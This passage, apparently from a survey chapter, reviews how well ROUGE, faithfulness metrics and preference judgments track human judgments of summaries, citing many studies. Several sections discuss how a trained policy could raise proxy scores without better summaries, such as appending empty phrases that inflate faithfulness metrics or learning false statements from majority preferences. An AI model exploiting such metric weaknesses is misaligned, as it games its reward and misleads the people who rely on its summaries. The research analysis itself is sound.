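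A developer choosing between two systems needs system-level agreement. Summary-level agreement matters to anyone who uses a metric to pick the best of several summaries, or as the reward in training, where each summary's score guides updates to the model.

### The original validation

Lin tested 17 versions of ROUGE on the data from the first three rounds of DUC. The human scores were NIST's coverage scores, for which an assessor judged how much of one reference a summary covered. The correlations below are system-level values of Pearson's $r$, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. They use one reference and keep common words.

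| Task | Systems | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One article, 100 words, 2001 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| One article, 100 words, 2002 | 14 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One article, 10 words, 2003 | 14 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2001 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2002 | 10 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Several articles, 100 words, 2003 | 18 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

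ROUGE earned its reputation from very good results on single articles, but its results on sets of articles were much weaker. In 2001, ROUGE-1's multi-document correlation with human scores across 14 systems was 0.48, below the roughly 0.53 needed to distinguish it from zero at the usual 95 percent level. Ignoring common words raised it to 0.86. Lin suspected that the human scores were partly responsible for the weaker results, since assessors had judged only about 30 summaries per system in two of the three multi-document rounds, compared with 149 to 624 in the single-document tasks. Lin concluded that ROUGE worked well for single documents and left agreement on multi-document summaries as an open problem.

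The validation described so far covered only news and one human measure of content. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, note that researchers later used ROUGE for scientific papers, social media and other material without repeating the validation. They ran nine summarization methods on 20 biomedical articles and compared ROUGE with Pyramid scores. The correlation was 0.45 for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, 0.82 for ROUGE-2 and 0.88 for ROUGE-3. Cohan and Goharian attribute the weak correlations to paraphrase, which is common when people summarize long technical texts. But paraphrase should disrupt three-word matches more than single-word matches, and ROUGE-3 did best. Perhaps any summary of a biomedical paper contains the paper's technical terms, so single-word matches do little to distinguish better summaries from worse ones. Nine methods are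 too few to settle the matter, but the choice of ROUGE version clearly made a large difference to the correlation.

### One name, 192 scores

Graham (2015), in *Re-evaluating Automatic Summarization with BLEU and 192 Shades of ROUGE*, counted the versions of ROUGE. A user picks one of eight ways to count matches, and decides whether to reduce words to their stems and whether to include common words. The user also chooses between precision, recall and $F$, and between the mean and the median over summaries. That makes $8 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 2 = 192$ versions.

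Graham also objected to coverage as the human standard, because it is a kind of recall and so favors recall-based metrics, and because, like Pyramid, it ignores the order of sentences. Graham therefore averaged coverage with NIST's ratings of linguistic quality, using data from DUC 2004. The 192 versions of ROUGE had correlations with this combined score ranging from 0.29 to 0.79. The best version was mean ROUGE-2 precision with stemming and common words removed. BLEU, a precision-based score from machine translation, reached 0.80. The choice of human standard also affected the results, since the same best version of ROUGE had a correlation of 0.88 with coverage alone and 0.66 with linguistic quality alone.

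A difference between two such correlations may be due to chance. Earlier studies had computed a margin of error for each metric separately, which is not enough to rule out chance, because both metrics score the same summaries and tend to misjudge the same ones. Graham used the Williams test, which accounts for the correlation between the two metrics. One version of ROUGE-3 trailed BLEU by 0.07, a significant difference, while one version of ROUGE-L trailed it by 0.14 without the difference being significant, because its scores were less closely related to BLEU's. BLEU's lead over the best version of ROUGE was not significant either, and many other versions were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The top scorer among 192 candidates on one dataset probably ranked first partly by chance, so the wide spread is better supported than the recommendation.

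Because of this spread, the choice of ROUGE version affected how similar systems ranked. Graham rescored twelve systems from a 2014 comparison that had used a recall-based version of ROUGE-2. With the best version, the fourth-place system moved to first and the second-place system fell to seventh, but all seven advanced systems still scored higher than all five simple baselines.

Graham's versions of ROUGE all came from a correct program, but a reader often cannot tell which version a paper used or whether its program was correct. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand papers that reported ROUGE. Most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores, and many used software packages that compute ROUGE incorrectly. Two papers' scores may therefore differ even if their summaries are equally good.

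### Newer systems

By 2019 most research had moved to neural networks and to CNN/DM. *Neural Text Summarization* repeated the validation under those conditions, using summaries of 100 articles by 13 systems. Five people rated each summary for relevance, consistency with the source, fluency and coherence. Across individual summaries from all the systems, Pearson's $r$ between ROUGE and the ratings was between 0.03 and 0.08. ROUGE and the raters agreed somewhat better on the ranking of the systems, with a Kendall's $\tau$ (which compares the order of pairs) of about 0.3. For extractive systems alone, $\tau$ was between 0.42 and 0.49. Using ten reference summaries instead of one did not improve agreement, contrary to what Lin had found.

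These figures are far below Lin's 0.99, but much of the gap comes from what each study compared. Lin's figures were for averages over hundreds of summaries, while Pearson's $r$ in the 2019 study was for single summaries. The 13 systems in the 2019 study were also far more alike, with ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6 on the full CNN/DM test set.

A narrow range lowers a correlation even if the metric is as accurate as before. Suppose that a metric's score equals true quality plus a random error. If quality varies among systems with a standard deviation of $\sigma_q$, and the error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$, the correlation is

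$$r = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

With $\sigma_q = 3$ and $\sigma_e = 1$, $r$ is 0.95. If a field progresses until its systems differ by only a tenth as much, $\sigma_q$ is 0.3 and $r$ falls to 0.29. The errors are the same size as before, but they are now larger than the differences researchers want to measure.

This effect was central to a dispute about high-quality summaries. Peyrard (2019) observed that the human judgments used to validate metrics came mostly from summaries worse than those of current systems. Lacking human judgments of better summaries, Peyrard compared the metrics with each other, using a search program to generate summaries across the whole range of scores. Metrics that agreed over the full range disagreed strongly about the high-scoring summaries, so at least some of them had to be wrong about the summaries that mattered most.

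Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) reran Peyrard's experiment in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*. Peyrard had compared the full range of summaries with its top part, so the comparison could not separate the effect of higher quality from the effect of a narrower range. Bhandari and colleagues instead divided the range into three equal parts and measured agreement within each. On data from TAC, a later series of NIST evaluations, the $\tau$ between ROUGE-2 and BERTScore (another metric that compares words by meaning) was 0.66 over the full range, 0.33 in the top third, 0.38 in the middle third and 0.24 in the bottom third. The metrics agreed less when the summaries were of similar quality, whether good or bad.

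The correction changes the explanation more than the practical advice. Good systems score within a narrow range, so the metrics will still disagree when researchers compare them. Neither study could show which metric was right, because both measured how well the metrics agreed with each other rather than with people. Bhandari and colleagues also found that the metrics agreed less when the references used more words that were not in the source, and they advised caution with such datasets.

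Their other paper collected new human judgments for 25 leading systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive, on 100 CNN/DM articles, using a version of LitePyramid adapted to a single reference. The dataset is called REALSumm. On TAC, the best metrics had been MoverScore and JS-2, which compares how often pairs of words occur. On the new data, both had a correlation of only about 0.1 with human judgments for extractive systems, and ROUGE-2 was the best metric overall. Results on TAC were therefore a poor guide to choosing a metric for CNN/DM.

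Bhandari and colleagues then progressively removed the weakest systems. On TAC data from 2009, the correlation between ROUGE-2 and human scores turned negative when fewer than 50 of the best systems remained. For abstractive systems on CNN/DM, the correlation stayed high however few remained, although there were too few systems to test for significance. A metric therefore does not always become less reliable as the systems it compares improve.

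But REALSumm may overstate how well ROUGE works. Its human scores record whether a summary contains the facts in the reference, while ROUGE measures overlap with the reference's words. Neither measures whether the summary adds anything false. This mattered little when most systems copied sentences from the source, but it matters more for systems that write their own. Huang and colleagues tested one such system, Bottom-Up, which first selects words from the article and then writes with them. It ranked fifth of ten by ROUGE-1 but ninth by human error scores, partly because it often misstated what the source said. A narrow range of scores cannot explain this discrepancy. The newer systems made a kind of mistake that ROUGE was not designed to detect and that its original validation hardly tested.

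### The gaps that researchers report

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found two differences between how validation studies test metrics and how researchers use them.

One concerns the number of articles. A paper on CNN/DM reports a ROUGE score averaged over all 11,490 test articles, while validation studies had computed ROUGE on only the 100 or so articles that people had judged. Deutsch and colleagues computed the metrics on all the articles and took the human scores from the judged ones. This reduced the random variation in the metrics' scores by about 99 percent. It also narrowed the margins of error around the correlations, by 51 percent on average on one dataset and 16 percent on the other. Those margins had been very wide. For ROUGE-2 on one dataset, the 95 percent interval for the correlation ran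 from -0.09 to 0.84.

The more damaging mismatch concerns the systems. Validation studies include every possible pair of systems, and many pairs are far apart in quality. Researchers mostly compare a new system with the best recent one. Deutsch and colleagues surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DM was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. They therefore computed the correlation again using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by at most that much. Their measure was Kendall's $\tau$:

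$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+T)(P+Q+U)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the human scores put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $T$ is the number of pairs tied only on the metric, and $U$ is the number tied only on the human scores. Without ties, $\tau$ is $(P-Q)/(P+Q)$, so a $\tau$ of 0 means that the metric puts half of the pairs in the same order as the human scores, which is what we would expect by chance.

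Deutsch and colleagues used human judgments from REALSumm and the relevance scores from *SummEval* (Fabbri and Kryściński, 2020). *SummEval* collected ratings from both experts and crowd workers. Over all pairs, the $\tau$ for ROUGE-1 was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. If there were no ties, this means ROUGE ordered about 73 and 87 percent of the pairs correctly. For pairs at most half a point apart, $\tau$ was 0.08 on SummEval and 0.0 on REALSumm. The best available estimate is therefore that a typical reported improvement in ROUGE is almost no help in predicting which system people would prefer.

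BERTScore had this problem too. On SummEval, its $\tau$ fell from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth. That is still well above chance, so close pairs are harder for every metric, but by different amounts.

The estimate for ROUGE rests on few cases. SummEval has 16 systems, which form 120 pairs, and about a fifth of these, or 24, were close enough to count. A $\tau$ of 0.08 on 24 pairs corresponds to 13 correct and 11 incorrect orderings. If three more pairs had been ordered correctly, $\tau$ would have been 0.33. The human scores are also uncertain. When Deutsch and colleagues drew new samples of the judged articles, the human rankings of the systems agreed at a $\tau$ of no more than about 0.85, and the uncertainty is greatest for systems of nearly equal quality. Some of ROUGE's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human scores. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge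 both problems and say that a definitive conclusion could be difficult to reach. But a researcher who wants to rely on a half-point difference in ROUGE needs evidence that the difference is meaningful, and these data do not provide it.

### The case for ROUGE

The same results explain why ROUGE was useful for so long. Deutsch and colleagues note that ROUGE ranks systems correctly when their scores differ by 5 to 10 points, and some systems did differ by that much. Those in REALSumm form groups of low, medium and high ROUGE scores, about 5 points apart. A developer early in a project, with versions that differ greatly, could use ROUGE to discard the bad ones.

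Deutsch and colleagues also argue that a long series of small ROUGE gains will probably lead to better systems, even though many of the individual steps are not real improvements, because the correlation over all pairs is positive. They compare this to how neural networks learn, through many small, noisy corrections that point in the right direction on average. The argument holds only if the errors are random. If systems gain points in a way that does not improve summaries, the false gains add up too.

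The plainest argument for ROUGE is that it costs much less than human evaluation. Bhandari and colleagues paid crowd workers 15 to 20 cents to judge a summary. At that rate, having four workers judge the output of 25 systems on 100 articles costs about $1,800, and covering the whole CNN/DM test set would cost about $200,000. ROUGE can score the whole set for the price of a little computing time.

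A program also gives the same summary the same score every time, unlike the assessors in DUC. With the full test set, the ranking of systems by ROUGE barely changes from one sample of articles to another, while rankings based on 100 human judgments per system change noticeably. Repeatability helps one team check another's result, provided that both use the same settings and a correct program. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, because a larger test set does not remove a bias.

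### What follows for other proxies

ROUGE is a proxy, a score that stands in for human judgments that are too slow or expensive to collect each time. Reward models and language models that act as judges are also proxies, but ROUGE's failures do not show that they are equally poor. For example, a reward model trained on human choices may well learn that "approved" and "rejected" are opposites.

A correlation with human judgments describes only the systems, type of text, human standard and distribution of score gaps in the study that measured it. ROUGE's agreement with people changed when researchers changed any of these. A figure such as "0.9 agreement with humans" therefore cannot show whether the proxy works for a pair of systems that are closer together, or better, than those behind the figure, and finding out requires new human judgments.

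This affects comparisons of alignment methods. If a reward model picks the better summary in 90 percent of test pairs, but most of those pairs set a good summary against an obviously bad one, its accuracy could still be close to 50 percent on pairs of good summaries from rival training methods. Deutsch and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a metric report its correlation separately for small, medium and large gaps, and that researchers spend their budget for human judgments on direct comparisons between similar systems. Researchers who use a proxy in training would have to repeat these checks as the policy changes.

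## Error annotation and faithfulness metrics

ROUGE compares a summary with a reference summary, not with the source, so it cannot detect a statement that the summarizer made up. Around 2020, researchers began checking for such statements directly, by having people mark the unsupported parts of summaries and by building metrics to do the same automatically. Accuracy was only one of the six qualities that Stiennon and colleagues' labelers looked for. It is hard to measure with either human annotators or metrics, though it sounds like the easiest of the six to define.

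Calling a summary accurate can mean that it is faithful (its source supports everything in it) or that it is factual (everything in it is true). Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article did not mention the year of the election, so a summary that dates it to 2016 is factual but not faithful. The opposite happens when a summary repeats a mistake in the article it summarizes.

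An unfaithful summary may contradict its source. In an example from Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues' *TRUE* (2022), the source reports that the activist Phyllis Schlafly died at 92, but the summary gives her age as 87. A summary may also add something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the year 2016. Researchers call both kinds of unsupported content hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues make a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the source, and extrinsic ones, which bring in material from elsewhere. In one case, the article names Sadiq Khan as Goldsmith's likely rival, but a system described him as a "former London mayor". This hallucination is intrinsic because both the name and the office come from the article.

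### Unsupported content in fluent summaries

Maynez and colleagues sampled 500 articles from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that uses each journalist's one-sentence introduction as the reference summary. Four neural systems summarized each article, giving 2,500 summaries including the references. Three trained annotators marked every span in each summary that the article did not support, ignoring other aspects of quality. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. Annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the hallucinated system summaries were still true, and a summary counted as true only if all three agreed that it was. The results, in percent of summaries, were as follows.

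| Writer | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 27.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 26.9 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 25.3 |
| Transformer started from BERT | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 34.7 |
| Journalists (references) | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | not checked |

More than 70 percent of every system's summaries contained unsupported content, most of it false. The best system started from BERT, a language model already trained on general text, which probably helped it guess correctly. ROUGE scores were of little use in detecting these errors. For example, a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor had a ROUGE-1 of 45.7, well above the same system's average of 30.0.

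The journalists' sentences contained unsupported content about as often as the systems' did. The journalists had written these sentences as introductions, with facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these facts were true. A model that imitates such references learns to include names, dates and titles from outside the article, which it has to guess because it lacks the journalist's knowledge. This is a clear example of Stiennon and colleagues' complaint that imitation passes on the faults of human summaries.

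XSum's one-sentence reference summaries lead models to invent details more than most references do, although Maynez and colleagues reasoned that a problem in one-sentence summaries must also affect longer ones. In SummEval, which uses CNN/DM articles, 81.6 percent of summaries counted as consistent, even though Honovich and colleagues required the top consistency rating from every expert.

The rate also depends on how researchers combine the annotators' marks. Under Maynez and colleagues' rule, about 23 percent of the 2,500 summaries were faithful. Honovich and colleagues reused the same annotations but took a majority vote on each summary, and 10.2 percent counted as faithful. Labels from different teams also conflict. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) merged nine annotated datasets for *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* and found 100 summaries that two teams had labeled differently.

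### How faithfulness metrics work

A textual entailment model reads two texts and estimates the probability that the first implies the second. With the source as the first text and the summary as the second, this probability can serve as a faithfulness score. One version of a metric called SummaC compares the texts sentence by sentence:

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{i}\ p(d_i \Rightarrow s_j)$$

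Here $s_1,\dots,s_m$ are the sentences of summary $S$, and $p(d_i \Rightarrow s_j)$ is the estimated probability that source sentence $d_i$ implies summary sentence $s_j$. Each summary sentence gets the score of the source sentence that supports it best, and the summary gets the average of these scores. Averaging can hide an error, because a summary with nine sentences that score 1 and one invented sentence that scores 0 gets 0.9, while a summary with ten faithful sentences that score 0.85 each gets 0.85. Taking the lowest sentence score would expose the invention, but Honovich and colleagues warn that it would also wrongly reject more faithful summaries.

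Question-answering metrics generate questions from the summary, answer them from the source, and compare the answers. For example, if the question is how old Schlafly was when she died, the answer is 87 in the summary and 92 in the source. Such a metric misses an error when too few of its questions are about it. Honovich and colleagues describe a report that French police had interviewed the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary said the claims were that she had worked illegally. Most of the generated questions had the same answer in both texts, so the summary scored well.

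A third type of metric splits a summary into short claims, checks each one and reports the share that pass. *CREDENCE* (2026) uses two versions of a sentence about a gene's effects on neurons to show how this can help. The versions share two correct claims and differ in the third, which is false in one of them. An entailment model accepted both versions when it checked them whole, but rejected the false claim when it checked the claims one at a time.

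The weakness of this approach is that the score depends on how finely one splits the text. Van Halteren and Teufel divided "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" into five factoids. If the man were German, the sentence would score 0 as one claim and 0.8 as five claims. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found similar effects, and that splitting did not consistently improve results across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths.

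The simplest method is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask it for a score. The model may rely on what it learned in training instead of on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested this on GPT-4o-mini in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, using Wikipedia articles altered to include a false statement. A faithful summary of an altered article repeats the falsehood, so a summary that states the truth instead is unfaithful. GPT-4o-mini scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the articles were correct. It was still right most of the time, but it sometimes mistook factuality for faithfulness. Such mistakes are most likely when a source departs from what the model learned in training, as with fiction or recent news.

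### Tests against human judgments

Honovich and colleagues tested 12 metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue and other texts. They measured how likely each metric was to score a random faithful text above a random unfaithful one, where guessing would give 50 percent. Two entailment metrics averaged 81.5 and 81.4 percent, a question-answering metric averaged 80.7, and the next best metric averaged 72.2. Averaging the scores of the top three gave 86.0, since they tended to fail on different texts. All three did worse on source texts longer than about 200 words.

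Some of the metrics' apparent failures were mistakes by the annotators. Honovich and colleagues reread 80 texts that all three of the best metrics had misjudged and found that 35 had the wrong label, compared with only 10 in a random sample of 100 texts. Correcting the labels would therefore improve the metrics' results most on the hard cases.

Tang and colleagues sorted their summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. On CNN/DM, the metric QAFactEval had a balanced accuracy of 80.3 percent for the oldest systems and 61.6 percent for the newest, which were BART, PEGASUS and T5. Balanced accuracy is the average of a metric's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries, so guessing gives 50 percent. The average drop across metrics was about ten points. The old systems made obvious mistakes, such as repeating themselves, and wrote 2,166 of the 3,100 test summaries. A metric could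 therefore do well overall by catching errors that newer systems no longer made. On XSum, accuracy did not decline consistently.

One reason for such failures is that a metric can predict human ratings without checking any facts. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) compared two trained metrics, FactCC and DAE, with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its source. Copied passages are usually faithful, but density cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. On SummEval, FactCC correlated at 0.36 with human ratings and 0.59 with density, while DAE correlated at 0.38 with human ratings and 0.76 with density.

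Durmus and colleagues then counted how often each measure ranked two systems in the same order as human raters did, first for all pairs of SummEval's 16 systems and again for pairs of systems that copied little but were highly faithful.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| New metric, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

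Within the second group, both trained metrics did worse than chance, though the percentages are based on few comparisons because the group contains only some of the 16 systems. Durmus and colleagues had trained the new metric so that a second model could not easily recover density from the metric's internal representation of a summary. Despite the few comparisons, the new metric's better results suggest that much of the trouble came from copying.

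A metric that responds to superficial features can also give a summary a higher score after changes that make it no more accurate. Ramprasad and Wallace added empty phrases such as "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. The scores of several trained metrics rose by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as when people corrected real errors. In one hand-picked case, the score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Scores from GPT-4o-mini barely changed.

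Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that the metrics were not built for phrases like these. But reinforcement learning favors any text that scores well, however odd. Before using a metric as a reward, a developer would need to test it on text deliberately written to raise its score, as well as on ordinary summaries.

### Metrics in 2025 and 2026

Summaries by modern language models contain subtler errors. *FaithBench* (2024) collected summaries by ten such models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that automatic detectors were only about 50 percent accurate. It used articles on which detectors had often disagreed, so this figure describes hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that a small open model with a different prompting method reached 71.9 percent balanced accuracy on the same benchmark.

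Model judges still make mistakes when they judge each sentence separately. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared model judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences from 100 summaries. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10 to 14 percent of sentences, depending on the benchmark. The least accurate, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on up to 29 percent. If a judge is wrong about 10 percent of sentences and its errors are independent, it has only a 59 percent chance ($0.9^5$) of judging every sentence correctly in a five-sentence summary, which is about the average length in this study.

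Summaries of long sources are even harder to check, because the evidence for one sentence may be scattered over many pages. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers without changing their meaning. Scores from all six metrics they tested changed to some degree. AlignScore dropped sharply when GPT-4o paraphrased summaries of judgments, and UniEval consistently mishandled sentences rewritten with logically equivalent negations. MiniCheck was much more stable. Stability isn't enough, though, because a metric that gave every summary the same score would pass this test perfectly.

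Simple metrics can work well on unfamiliar material. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied hotel highlights, which are short advertising lines that a language model writes from a hotel's description. For 120 highlights, it compared metric scores with the share of about 20 people who saw an error. The share of a highlight's words that also appeared in the description had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments, higher than most trained metrics, including BERTScore at 0.57. A recent entailment model did slightly better, at 0.67, while an older one reached only 0.08. In this setting, invented facts often introduce words that aren't in the description, such as "Hudson River" in a highlight for a hotel in Dubai. Word overlap would not detect the error if a highlight said that a hotel was not near the mall when the description said it was.

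Schmidtová and colleagues also asked model judges to mark the exact location of errors in a larger set. GPT-4o marked far too many and o3-mini far too few. Gemma 3 came closest to the overall distribution of errors that people marked, but it missed many statements that nobody could check against the description. The researchers conclude that language models are unreliable judges for this task.

The human annotations were a weak standard too. Only 24 percent of crowd workers passed the attention checks, and experts who examined a sample of the marked errors found that slightly over half were not errors. On shorter descriptions, GPT-4o's marks overlapped with one group of workers' marks about as much as the two groups' marks overlapped with each other. The experiment therefore cannot show precisely how far the judges fell short, and those judges are well behind the models of late 2026.

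Overall scores can also mislead. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that UniEval did well on one dialogue dataset because it labeled almost everything a hallucination. Combining metrics reduces such problems, as it did for Honovich and colleagues. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) trained a model to weight several metrics according to human judgments. The combined score agreed better with people in every area they tested.

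New metrics also measure particular kinds of error. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, score names, relations and quantities separately. Their example is a summary that correctly reports who bought a company but gives the price as $4.2 billion instead of $2.8 billion. They combine the three scores with a harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls down the combined score. Across SummEval's 16 systems, the combined score had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE. With so few systems, the 95 percent interval around 0.66 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9. SummEval's systems also belong to the generations that Tang and colleagues studied, so the result is weak evidence about summaries written in 2026.

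### Checking against the source or against the world

All these metrics need a rule for statements that are true but absent from the source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used web searches to separate true additions from false ones. *FaithBench* has a "benign" label for additions that general knowledge supports. A metric that checks only the source counts even true additions as errors, which can change whether people or models appear more accurate.

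In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries from five datasets with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The material included Chinese fiction, news, talks, European Union law and, in a dataset called SciNews, popular accounts of research papers. Four metrics split each summary into claims and checked them, first against both the source and the web, then against the source alone.

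With web evidence, the human summaries scored higher than the models' by an average of 0.04 to 0.13. With only the source as evidence, they scored 0.063 to 0.065 higher on four datasets, but on SciNews every model scored higher (0.724 to 0.752) than the human summaries (0.689). People who explain research to a general audience add background that the paper leaves out, and Liu and colleagues' instructions for SciNews invited such explanations. For the other four datasets, they told the models to add nothing.

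Maynez and colleagues' figures contain a similar reversal. When summaries were checked against the articles alone, their best system was slightly more faithful than the journalists, with hallucinations in 73.1 percent of its summaries and 76.9 percent of theirs. But nearly two thirds of the system's summaries were neither faithful nor true by the unanimous rule, while the journalists' additions were presumably correct.

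Web evidence may have favored the human summaries in Liu and colleagues' test, because those summaries were already public. A search could return the summary itself, or an article based on it, and count that as support. This is less of a concern for the other four datasets, where the human summaries scored higher even without web evidence. All four metrics also used GPT-5.4 to split and check claims, so they share its weaknesses. In the same study, human and model judges also rated the human summaries as more faithful.

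Whether to check a summary against its source alone or also against outside facts depends on the summary's purpose. A lawyer reading a summary of a contract needs to know what that contract says, and a true statement about contracts in general could mislead them. A reader of popular science may need background that a source-only metric penalizes. A claim that models are "more factual than people" is incomplete unless it specifies the evidence used to check the summaries.

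### Errors in summaries for real users

Errors in everyday use are often subtler than an invented name. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten widely used models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the study supported. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high for model summaries as for human ones. Most models overgeneralized even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

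Suppose a trial found that a drug helped most of its patients, and a summary reads "the drug helps patients." The summary leaves out the limit on who benefited. Every important word still comes from the source, so word overlap would be high, and a question about what the drug does would get nearly the same answer from both texts. A metric that catches false names and numbers could therefore miss a serious distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee tested models from 2025 and earlier, so the rates they reported may not hold for current models.

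The hotel study also estimated the consequences of errors. Crowd workers marked 20 percent of highlights as containing something the description did not support, 19 percent as misleading and 7 percent as contradicting the description. Experts examined 60 of the marked errors and dismissed 32 as no error. They thought that 13 were unlikely to bring complaints, that another 13 might, and that only two would probably lead to a request for compensation or damage to the company's reputation. A count of errors gives all 60 the same weight, but a company would care most about the last two.

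### Truthfulness as a separate measure

In the wedding-dress example, four of seven labelers preferred the summary with a false statement. Training can exaggerate such a narrow majority, as it did with the 60-40 split. By the same calculation, it would multiply the odds of the false summary relative to the accurate one by about 315. Training on overall preferences can therefore lead a policy to write false statements even if every labeler values accuracy, as long as most of them value something else slightly more in that case.

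A separate measure of faithfulness would reveal this, but a developer still has to decide how much to give up for accuracy. Maynez and colleagues used an entailment model to choose among their four systems' summaries of each article. The share of faithful summaries rose from 26.9 percent for the best single system to 31.5 percent, while average ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. Further training the entailment model on the human annotations improved both results, to 31.7 percent faithful and a ROUGE-1 of 37.3. The metric was still useful for choosing among four summaries, but that is a much milder test than training a policy to maximize it.

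Faithfulness alone would be a poor target. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a source always entails its own first sentence, so a policy could score perfectly by copying only that sentence. A developer therefore also needs a measure of content. If one training method then produces more faithful summaries and another produces more complete ones, neither is better aligned until someone decides how much each quality matters. A comparison based on overall preference also depends on this decision, but labelers make it anew for each pair of summaries and don't record it.

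## Preference studies with people and model judges

In a preference study, people read two or more summaries of a text and say which is better. Labelers make the same judgment when they produce training data for RLHF, so these studies give the most direct evidence about what such data rewards. Since 2022, they have also contributed to a dispute over whether language models already summarize as well as people.

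### GPT-3 and the problem of poor references

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared news summaries by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model given only a description of the task, with those of smaller models fine-tuned on summarization datasets. People strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, although these scored about seven ROUGE-L points lower. Deutsch and colleagues had found ROUGE reliable for gaps of 5 to 10 points, but most of the systems they tested had learned from the same references that ROUGE used for scoring. GPT-3 had not, and its summaries scored lower by a gap of that size even though people preferred them. However, the raters received no definition of quality, and their choice was unanimous for fewer than 30 percent of articles.

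Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, traced much of the problem to the reference summaries. Crowd workers rated summaries of 100 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum without knowing who had written them. On XSum, they judged 37 percent of the references faithful, compared with 97 percent of the summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. When the researchers showed Instruct Davinci five XSum references as examples, its rate fell to 77 percent. The references also made automatic metrics less reliable. Across systems, ROUGE-L had a correlation of -0.27 with faithfulness on XSum, which became clearly positive when the researchers used better references.

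The better summaries came from six freelance writers, who took 12 to 15 minutes and earned $4 for each summary of about 50 words. Six people then compared 100 of these summaries with Instruct Davinci's. The model consistently wrote about twice as many words as requested, so the researchers asked it for 25 to keep length from influencing the result. The raters preferred the writers and the model equally often, although the model had easily beaten the dataset references.

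Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, mattered more than size. On CNN/DM, a small instruction-tuned model, thought to have 350 million parameters, scored 4.26 out of 5 for relevance, while a model with 175 billion parameters but no such training scored 3.50. Some instruction tuning uses human feedback, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of feedback from that of better data or practice on many tasks, so the result does not show that RLHF caused the improvement.

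Some researchers have since replaced the old references with summaries by language models. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this, citing the high ratings that model summaries received in earlier preference studies. The new references are probably better, but any bias in those ratings carries over into them, and a small model can score higher by writing like a large one.

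### "Almost dead" or "not dead yet"

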